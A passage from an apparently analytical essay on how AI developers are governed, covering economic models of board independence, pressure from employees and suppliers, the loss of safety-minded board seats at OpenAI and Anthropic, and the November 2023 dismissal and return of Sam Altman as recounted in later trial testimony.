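The trade-off is fairly simple in the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005), although the notation here is lighter than theirs. Let I, from 0 to 1, be the board's independence from the chief executive. Better advice is worth A to the chief executive, and v is the uncertainty about the best project that remains after the advice. An informed board takes over the decision more often, and the increase in probability is Iv. Each time, the chief executive loses b, the value of being in charge, but gets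 back v because an informed board chooses more accurately. The chief executive shares information only if:

A ≥ Iv(b − v)

If b is greater than v, there is a cutoff at I = A / [v(b − v)]. The chief executive tells the board everything if I is below the cutoff and nothing if it is above. Real chief executives can be more selective, for example by sending a summary without the test results, but it is plausible that they would tell a board above the cutoff less.

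A stricter board can know less because the chief executive may share less information with it. Shareholders in the model sometimes choose a friendlier board so that the chief executive keeps sharing information. If the chief executive values control highly enough, shareholders may instead choose a fully independent board that works without that information.

In the formula, a larger A raises the cutoff, so a chief executive should put up with more scrutiny from a director whose advice is useful. The chief executive may tell more to a safety-minded director who knows how to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, than to an equally strict director without that knowledge. Distrust has the opposite effect, because directors in the model slant their advice to steer the chief executive, who knows this and learns less from the advice the further apart their aims are. The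 chief executive may therefore discount even good arguments from a director known for wanting slower launches.

Adams and Ferreira also studied a separate monitoring board, like those of German companies. In their model, the chief executive shares information freely with the advisory board, but with the monitoring board only when v is at least as large as b. Adams and Ferreira think audit committees work in a similar way. This suggests that a separate safety committee could be very strict without harming the chief executive's relations with the other directors, but it would need its own source of information, such as testers who report to it directly. Directors have a legal right to inspect records, but its usefulness is limited because they have to know what to ask for.

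AI itself may make the problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can get private advice from an AI system. In the model, the executive relies less on the board for advice and shares less information with it, and companies respond by choosing less independent boards. Giving directors AI tools helps but doesn't restore efficient monitoring. AI developers would presumably be among the first companies affected.

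### Pressure from people without votes

In these models, the conflict is among founders, investors, directors and managers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds staff and suppliers, who may have no formal control.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies give up social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a good price and plans to raise profits by letting the company pollute more. Each shareholder holds so few shares that refusing to sell would change nothing, so even those who dislike the plan tend to accept. Boards that want to stay in charge adopt the more polluting strategy before a bidder appears.

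Private AI developers don't have thousands of small shareholders, so the Harvard chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. Start-ups create them by paying in shares, because they are short of cash and banks won't lend to them. Shares make a risky strategy more attractive to employees because they could become rich if it succeeds, whereas employees paid only a salary would gain little and may lose their jobs if it fails. According to the chapter, OpenAI's valuation rose in about a year from $29 billion to $80 billion, the price set by a sale of employees' shares in February 2024.

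Suppliers can have the same mix of motives. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits, and the chapter cites an interview in which Altman said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. A special class of shares that stops investors from voting out a safety-minded director can't prevent researchers from resigning or a supplier from withdrawing its servers.

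The chapter uses the employee revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 as its main case and presents its account of the employees' motives as speculation. Staff might have backed Altman even if they had owned no shares, because they trusted him or thought the board had behaved badly. The argument shows that staff had a financial motive and the means to act on it, but not how much that motive mattered.

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, which draws lessons from the same events, Harvard corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita (2023) regards conventional governance design as ill-equipped for AI, according to a review in Jotwell, an online legal journal. The review says that OpenAI reversed Altman's removal to keep him from moving to Microsoft with key members of the team. If so, a credible offer of jobs let Microsoft change the result without a vote on the board.

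Tallarita also has a more basic worry, that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He accepts that good corporate governance can help for a while, but writes that it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda.

### Purpose as a source of money and staff

The case for drift is weaker if a safety mission is worth money. Some researchers may accept lower pay to work at a company they trust, and banks or hospitals may prefer a supplier that delays a faulty product. If this trust raises the investor's return when a dangerous model is held back from 4 to 8 in the payoff table above, split control gives the investor an average of 12 instead of 10. A founder who needs 12 no longer has to give up control over dangerous models, even though the investor still cares only about money.

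Hiring can also help. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior may be able to bring subordinates' interests closer to its own through recruitment and training, which would raise α. Staff who joined for the mission might then support a cautious board in a dispute, and their ability to leave would then protect the board. For this to work, the company would have to keep hiring such people as it grows from a few hundred employees to several thousand, and they would have to agree with the board about what the mission requires. They might not agree, because people who care about safety may sincerely think their own company should launch first.

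Founders can also shield the board from investors. Hart and Zingales suggest charter provisions that commit the company to its purpose, shares with extra votes, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who warn that unelected directors at AI companies can override shareholders in pursuit of a social mission. If they are right, drift is not inevitable, although investors who share their concern may want a lower share price or more rights in exchange for investing.

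The shield mainly protects against the original version of amoral drift, in which the pressure comes from shareholders. To resist pressure from staff and suppliers, a developer needs either to work with people who share its purpose or to depend less on those who don't. The Harvard chapter considers tying employees' shares to safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest after three years would vest before harms that take ten years to appear. It also considers bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. The company could use the money from these bonds to pay staff in cash, but it would need to find enough investors willing to buy them.

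### Vacancies and new seats

A safety presence on a board can also shrink without any dispute. Suppose that a share q of the safety seats falls vacant each year and that each successor is safety-minded with chance s. A seat is still safety-minded a year later if its holder stays, which has chance 1 − q, or leaves and has a like-minded successor, which has chance qs. If no other seat turns safety-minded, the expected share of the original safety seats left after n years is:

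(1 − q(1 − s))^n

As an illustration, with q = 0.25, which means that directors stay for four years on average:

| Chance that a successor is safety-minded (s) | Share left after 5 years | Share left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 78% |

How long safety representation lasts depends heavily on the choice of successors. Even a board that picks a safety-minded successor half the time (s = 0.5) loses, on average, about half its safety seats in five years. Individual boards can differ widely from this average. If a board has two such seats and they change hands independently, there is a 26% chance that both are still safety-minded after five years and a 24% chance that neither is.

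The formula probably overestimates how long safety-minded representation lasts on a self-perpetuating board, because it keeps s constant. On such a board, s is likely to fall each time a safety-minded director leaves.

Adding seats reduces the share further. Two safety-minded directors on a board of six have 33% of the votes and need to persuade two colleagues to form a majority. On a board of eleven, they have 18% and need to persuade four. If the larger board also has s = 0.5 and q = 0.25, the expected safety share after five years is about 9%. This can happen without anyone removing a director or changing a safety body's formal rights.

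### Checking the predictions against cases

These predictions are unproven because each depends on assumptions that may not hold at a particular company. The arithmetic of succession is the easiest to check, since directors' names and dates of service are usually public and one can count vacancies to estimate q and s. But a few departures give only a rough estimate, and people will disagree about which directors were safety-minded.

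One could test Aghion and Bolton's account by comparing a safety body's rights before and after each funding round. The rights should weaken most when the company is short of money and has few willing investors. A safety body that survives a round with many eager investors is therefore weak evidence against the theory, much weaker than a company that kept every safety right while badly short of money would be.

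Real authority is harder to measure than formal authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, after allowing for proposals that subordinates hold back. A more informative measure may be whether directors received the board papers before or after managers had made the decision.

Adams and Ferreira think it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. Sworn testimony could help if it showed that board papers became less detailed soon after a strict director joined. If the chief executive had always kept the board poorly informed, that would suggest a cause other than the director's arrival.

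Testing the claim about superstakeholders requires evidence on how many shares employees held. Money would be a good explanation if staff with large unsold shareholdings opposed a cautious board much more often than colleagues with few shares. If both groups opposed it equally often, loyalty to the chief executive or anger at the board would be a better explanation.

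## Seats held by a safety funder at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between 2017 and 2024, people from Open Philanthropy sat on the boards of OpenAI and later Anthropic. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants in several fields, including the risks of advanced AI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board in 2017, and Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member, later sat on Anthropic's. Both resigned, apparently because the seat conflicted with something else in their life or work. There is no evidence that investors forced either of them out.

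### What Open Philanthropy got for $30 million

In early 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a much broader proposal of $30 million in general support over three years and a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

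Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research its money would pay for. It regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading groups explicitly working towards AI capable of transforming society. It thought that close involvement with one of them would increase safety research in industry and make the subject more respectable. It also admitted that it could not plan ten years ahead, and wanted to be well placed to react to whatever happened.

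Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), work on future policy problems, and good basic research. Few outside directors spend that much time with the staff. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the visits should have made him more likely to know enough to judge a proposal for himself.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped Karnofsky learn what was happening at OpenAI, but they led to his departure from the board four years later. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication, so it is the two parties' agreed public account of the deal.

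OpenAI said its nonprofit received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's grant, the grant was roughly a fifth of the total.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years, before deciding whether to renew it. It did not mention any right to keep the seat after the payments stopped or to choose Karnofsky's successor. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had brought "a board seat for Open Philanthropy for a few years", which also suggests a temporary arrangement.

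### The seat as OpenAI grew

The $10 million a year that Karnofsky's organisation was giving OpenAI was soon small compared with what OpenAI expected to need. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published to answer Musk's criticism, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. By that summer, they and Musk had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. Karnofsky had then been on the board for only a few months.

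Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said this would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI, although journalists later reported that he had proposed taking over and that the other leaders had refused. The remaining directors were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky, so Karnofsky briefly had a quarter of the votes before the board grew. Loeber reconstructed the board's membership in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, using tax filings, company posts and archived web pages.

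| Date | Directors | Karnofsky's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 17% |
| February 2018, after Musk left | 4 | 25% |
| March 2019 | 8 | 13% |
| May 2021 | 9 | 11% |

His share of the board's votes fell by more than half in a little over three years. Safety-minded representation fell by less, because at least one of the new directors, Tasha McCauley, also cared a great deal about safety.

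In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That is more than 400 times the grant. An investor of this size would normally bargain over board seats, but Microsoft was investing in the subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board still controlled. This structure is probably the main reason Karnofsky's seat survived OpenAI's change of business model.

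Karnofsky's seat also outlasted the grant. The payments were due to end in 2020, but OpenAI's tax filing for that year still listed him as a director, and he stayed until the autumn of 2021. The board chose its own members and could have replaced him, so the other directors evidently did not think his seat depended on yearly payments.

At least one serious dispute reached OpenAI's board while Karnofsky was on it. The New York Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the directors to push Altman out, and left to form Anthropic when this failed. Willison quotes the report in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Nobody has said publicly how Karnofsky responded. He was badly placed to take either side because his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

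### Who chose Helen Toner?

Karnofsky gave that marriage as his reason for leaving, according to Loeber. Anthropic was becoming a major competitor, and he would have been reading OpenAI's confidential papers while his wife helped run Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time, but his name disappeared from the list of directors on its website between October and November 2021.

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take over his seat. The timing and her former job make this plausible, but Loeber offers no document or testimony. He also describes the seat as apparently permanent, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's "few years". A reader replied to Loeber that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner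 but not forced the board to accept her.

The reader's version fits the rest of the evidence better. Even if the grant agreement had promised Toner a seat, the directors would still have had to vote her in. Personal recommendations seem to have mattered a lot on this board. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, who had been an adviser to OpenAI and stayed in touch with Musk, testified in 2026 that Altman had invited her to become a director. Karnofsky may well have suggested Toner in the same informal way.

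McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had no such link to the grant. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said in a video deposition that she joined in November 2018 and was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure because it seemed built to resist pressure from investors. She added that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. It is unclear how she was chosen, but Loeber believes she was meant to be an independent director.

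Loeber thinks McCauley's and Toner's votes were too predictable because both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. The overlap shows that the funder's network extended beyond its one seat, but AI safety was a small field and the same people sat on many of its boards. A shared advisory role is weak evidence that two directors will vote together, and it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy told them how to vote.

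If Toner did take over from Karnofsky, like-minded people held the seat for about six years and eight months. That is longer than the succession arithmetic would predict for a board that chose successors without regard to their views. The safety-minded directors, Toner and McCauley, went from two votes in nine to two in six in 2023, because Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd left between January and July and the board did not replace them. Toner and McCauley both resigned that November, after the board had dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Hetzner (2024) also dates Toner's service from 2021 to late 2023.

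### Luke Muehlhauser at Anthropic

The Anthropic seat is much less well documented. Muehlhauser worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the funder's two main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. But it is unclear when Muehlhauser joined the board or who had the right to appoint him, and there seems to be no equivalent of the 2017 grant announcement. Some early investors may have had a formal right to the seat, or the founders may simply have asked someone they trusted.

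Anthropic announced Muehlhauser's departure on 29 May 2024, according to Plushcap (2024), a catalogue of technology companies' posts. The same announcement said that Jay Kreps, who runs the data software company Confluent, was joining the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed Kreps, and Anthropic said Muehlhauser had "separately" decided to step down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser reportedly gave a more specific reason, that the board seat conflicted with the funder's advocacy on AI policy.

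This worry was reasonable, because a funder that campaigns for rules on AI developers is easier to dismiss if one of its staff is a director of a developer that those rules would help or hurt. But Muehlhauser could have dealt with the conflict by leaving the policy work to colleagues, and a vote on Anthropic's board was arguably worth more than his contribution to that work. Leaving the board would also have seemed a smaller loss if his seat was about to change hands anyway. TIME reported that month that the Trust, which then elected one of five directors, would elect two from July and three from November. Outside observers have inferred that Muehlhauser's seat was the one due to pass to the Trust in July.

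Anthropic treated the two changes as unrelated, though people sometimes describe Kreps as his replacement. The board had four members afterwards. Either way, the effect on the board's mix of views was much the same, because someone whose job was reducing risks from AI left in the same week that a software executive joined. By April 2026 the board had seven members, all named in Anthropic's announcement of the newest one, and none came from Open Philanthropy.

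Open Philanthropy lost its board seats at both companies because its people had other commitments. Commercial pressure contributed only indirectly. Karnofsky had a conflict because OpenAI and Anthropic had become business rivals, and Muehlhauser had one because regulation had begun to matter to Anthropic's business. As AI developers get larger, such conflicts will probably disqualify more of the staff of a funder active across the whole field. A director with fewer ties would avoid these conflicts, but might also know less and have a harder time getting invited onto a board.

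### What did the OpenAI seat achieve?

The people behind the grant have described its effects only in general terms. Karnofsky told Patel that the grant was meant to give them a part in OpenAI's decisions at an early and important time, and that this had brought benefits. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably took the risks more seriously than whatever company would otherwise have been in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world.

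Moskovitz gave a fuller answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He is not neutral, since Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* describes him and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the organisation's main funders. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what more anyone could legally share, and he thought it generally very hard to show what difference a director has made.

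He was more definite about the money. He thought that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant, that it would probably have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, and that other early donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI development a little and doubted that it had sped it up.

One critic in the thread was not persuaded, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those invented numbers, and taking OpenAI's donations as $135 million in total, the chance of at least one success is:

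1 − 0.99^135 ≈ 74%

Without the $30 million from Open Philanthropy it would be:

1 − 0.99^105 ≈ 65%

The grant would then have added nine percentage points, which is a lot if one thinks that OpenAI's success set off a dangerous race. The difference would be close to zero if other donors had given the money instead. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders. He also rejected the analogy because, in his experience on the board of another AI research company, investors would pay for smaller signs of progress. The disagreement is mostly about how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, and its later success with investors doesn't settle how it would have done in 2017.

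Soon after the announcement, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the seat's low price was a problem. Some people thought the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the funding OpenAI eventually expected. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, so outsiders would naturally read it as a sign of strong confidence in OpenAI.

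Several readers objected in the comments. One wrote that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it was not obvious that it needed anyone's approval. The same reader suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for nothing, and asked for a donation only to make it easier to turn other organisations away. Another pointed out that pledges of a billion dollars did not mean OpenAI had that much in the bank. A third said they had never met anyone who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant.

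Hoffman replied that he was worried about people who would later look for a way to help with AI safety, see OpenAI among the funder's grants and conclude that the experts approved of it. On the pledges, he argued that if the money was important to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he believed was making the danger worse.

The donation figures support the reader who doubted the pledges, because a fifth of a charity's income is a substantial sum. But they do not contradict Hoffman's second argument, which Moskovitz's recollections support slightly. According to Moskovitz, Altman did not see the seat as something given in exchange for the money, and was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. If that is right, Altman presumably wanted Karnofsky's advice, his organisation's good name, or both.

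Hoffman's argument is strongest where it describes a risk that Open Philanthropy's announcement did not discuss, that readers would take the grant as an endorsement of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy expected only that the size of the grant would surprise them. An endorsement would also be hard to take back once Karnofsky had left. But the argument doesn't show that the deal was bad. An endorsement might have drawn cautious researchers to OpenAI who then made it safer, or able people who mostly sped up its work. Whether the seat was worth the risk depends on what Karnofsky changed while he held it.

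### Why the minutes matter

It is hard to tell, for example, how much Karnofsky influenced OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. OpenAI adopted the cap while he was a director, and a safety-minded director would have had good reason to argue for it. But he may have proposed it, improved its terms, or approved a plan that Altman and Brockman had already settled on, and the public would have seen the same cap in each case.

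Board minutes could help distinguish these possibilities. They normally record who attended, what papers the directors had, what they decided and sometimes who objected. If the board saw a draft without a cap at one meeting, Karnofsky asked for a cap, and the draft at the next meeting had one, that would be fairly good evidence of his influence. Minutes showing that he raised safety at every meeting and that nothing changed afterwards would be evidence against it.

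Even full minutes would miss a good deal. Karnofsky planned to be at OpenAI about once a week, so much of his influence may have come from conversations with staff, and managers may have dropped ideas they expected him to dislike. Tracing this influence would require emails and early drafts. A comparison with DeepMind, the other developer Open Philanthropy had singled out, would be a poor substitute, because Google already owned DeepMind and it differed from OpenAI in too many other ways.

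Outsiders can't demand any of these records from a private nonprofit, and even the public list of directors was unreliable. OpenAI named Zilis as a director in a March 2019 post, its tax filing for that year left her out, and she testified that she joined in 2020. Lawsuits are the most likely source of better evidence, because lawyers can obtain internal documents and question directors under oath. But lawyers tend to ask about the decisions in dispute, and the Musk trial was mostly about Altman's conduct and the move towards profit, so Karnofsky's four years of asking colleagues to think about safety may never be examined in detail.

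## The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Many of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so this dispute is much better documented than Karnofsky's four years on the same board.

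### How four directors became a majority

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left by the end of July. Hoffman had investments in other AI companies, Zilis had children with Musk, who founded a competitor, xAI, that year, and Hurd was running for U.S. president. The New York Times reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

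The empty seats reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss the chief executive from five, on a board of nine, to four, on a board of six. Only four directors voted to dismiss Altman. One more director on his side would not have saved him, because four is also a majority of seven, but two would have produced a four-to-four tie.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

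The new majority was not a close group. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A few weeks later he voted with her. McCauley's testimony covered the same episode. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to leave.

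### What the directors had not heard

The outside directors complained mainly that they could not supervise OpenAI when its chief executive controlled what they heard. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Their best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much, and that she concluded Altman had little interest in helping the board do its job. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times) quotes Zilis as saying that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release came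 "without any semblance of board communication".

Zilis is a useful witness because she left the board before the vote and had no decision of her own to defend. She also sent Altman a friendly message after his dismissal. But Musk's lawyers called her to testify, she works for his company Neuralink, and she is the mother of four of his children. Her account of the ChatGPT release matches Toner's and McCauley's, so it seems secure that Altman didn't bring the release to the board beforehand. Whether this reflects badly on him is more debatable. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and boards don't normally approve releases, so he may not have thought it worth raising with the board.

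The directors also heard about a disputed safety review. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department saw no need for OpenAI's internal safety board to review a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. She checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the department, and got a different answer. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

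Sutskever passed this story on to the outside directors without speaking to Kwon. When asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through the safety board, he said he did not know. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that Altman misreported a colleague's advice to Murati, but much weaker evidence that a model was not reviewed.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that a chief executive had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe.

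Another allegation was that Altman had not been open with the board about his ownership stake in OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. Zilis described a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company without an official product, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said the idea "felt super out of left field". Directors who don't know what the chief executive owns can't judge whose interests a deal serves, but this is an ordinary complaint about governance that would apply equally to a company outside AI.

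### From the vote to the settlement

Sutskever put his case to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in a 52-page memo, probably at D'Angelo's request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

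On Thursday 16 November, all four signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive (Field 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. The board wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (The Verge, 2026), but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

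By the weekend, some directors were considering a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei on the Saturday or Sunday. He was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were more open to it, and he recalled Toner as the most receptive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

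OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply makes sense as a statement about charities, since a nonprofit has to serve its purpose and does not have to keep a particular business alive, but it can't have reassured anyone whose job depended on the business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case.

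On Sunday 19 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, still had no clear explanation for Altman's removal. At 7:31 that morning its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that, in their "best understanding", Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with his boss. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the message. The board said in a second statement that day that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again gave no details.

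That evening Altman and Murati began an exchange of 78 text messages that lasted 14 hours. D'Angelo was trying to persuade the other directors to accept a new line-up for the board, but Altman wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati, the board's interim chief executive, had by then rehired Altman, and the directors replaced her overnight with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

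On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Nadella offered to hire every other OpenAI employee. Within days, more than 750 people, nearly the whole staff, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he was a director and had voted to remove Altman. Early that Monday morning, Murati had texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

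Employees also had money at stake. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to outside investors, and most of the people who signed the letter must have known about the sale. It went through the following February and valued OpenAI at $80 billion.

The board agreed to take Altman back on Tuesday 21 November. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. The number of safety-minded directors fell from two out of six to none out of three. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that the new members did not seem to her to have the same kind of safety experience.

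Microsoft had no board vote during the crisis and became a board observer only afterwards. But Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

### Which pressure moved which director

Sutskever told the court that he switched sides because he expected OpenAI to "be destroyed" otherwise, CTech reported. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman, so the staff letter probably affected him more than it did the others.

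Money may have been a second motive. Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI and said he had not been worried about losing it. His lawyer stopped him from stating its value, so it is hard to judge how much he stood to lose. He still held the stake in 2025, and it had grown since he left the company in 2024.

D'Angelo's motives are less clear. He voted for the dismissal, and two days later he was looking for a board that both sides could accept. He may have feared a collapse, as Sutskever did, or he may have wanted to save what he could of the board's position. He remained a director, which shows that voting against Altman did not automatically mean losing the seat.

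The threat of resignations seems to have had the least effect on Toner and McCauley, neither of whom worked for OpenAI or depended on it for a career. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the staff letter, Murati told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Toner and McCauley may have had the votes to hold out. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. If D'Angelo and Sutskever both favoured a settlement and an ordinary majority was needed, the vote would have been tied until Toner or McCauley agreed. Instead, both resigned, most likely because they had no way left to make the dismissal work. Anthropic had dropped out and Murati had changed sides. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have kept legal control of an organisation that no longer built anything.

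The old board won three concessions in return. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on as a link to the old board, and the new directors commissioned an outside review.

### A breakdown in trust

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review between December 2023 and March 2024, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the directors. It found that they had not acted out of worry about unsafe products, weak security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its money or what it had told customers, investors and business partners.

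WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The review found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

This answer to the old directors has an obvious weakness because OpenAI published only a summary of the report, and that summary came from a board created by the settlement. The board expressed full confidence in Altman in the same announcement. Zilis testified that her greatest worry was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who had hired WilmerHale, but he could not judge the investigation.

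Parts of the summary support the old directors. WilmerHale concluded that their Friday statement about Altman's candour had accurately described their reasons for firing him. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). A summary written only to clear Altman's name would probably have omitted these findings.

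The later testimony is mostly consistent with WilmerHale's findings. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati called her concerns "completely management related". The directors do not appear to have been trying to stop a particular model.

Trust and safety are hard to separate on a board like OpenAI's. A director who wants to prevent a dangerous release depends on the chief executive to say what is about to be released and who has checked it. If Altman misdescribed the legal advice about a safety review, that was both a failure of candour and a safety problem. Murati's written complaints to Altman in 2022 also concerned both management and pace. She objected to doing everything and doing it fast, while the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue. During the crisis, she texted Altman that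 the directors simply didn't want his "hand on agi" (AI that could match people at most work). The text was hurried and is only one message, but it suggests that at least some directors were thinking about more than office politics.

WilmerHale's finding is therefore probably right in the narrow sense that no specific safety dispute set off the dismissal, but safety may still have played a part.

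### How the lawsuit ended

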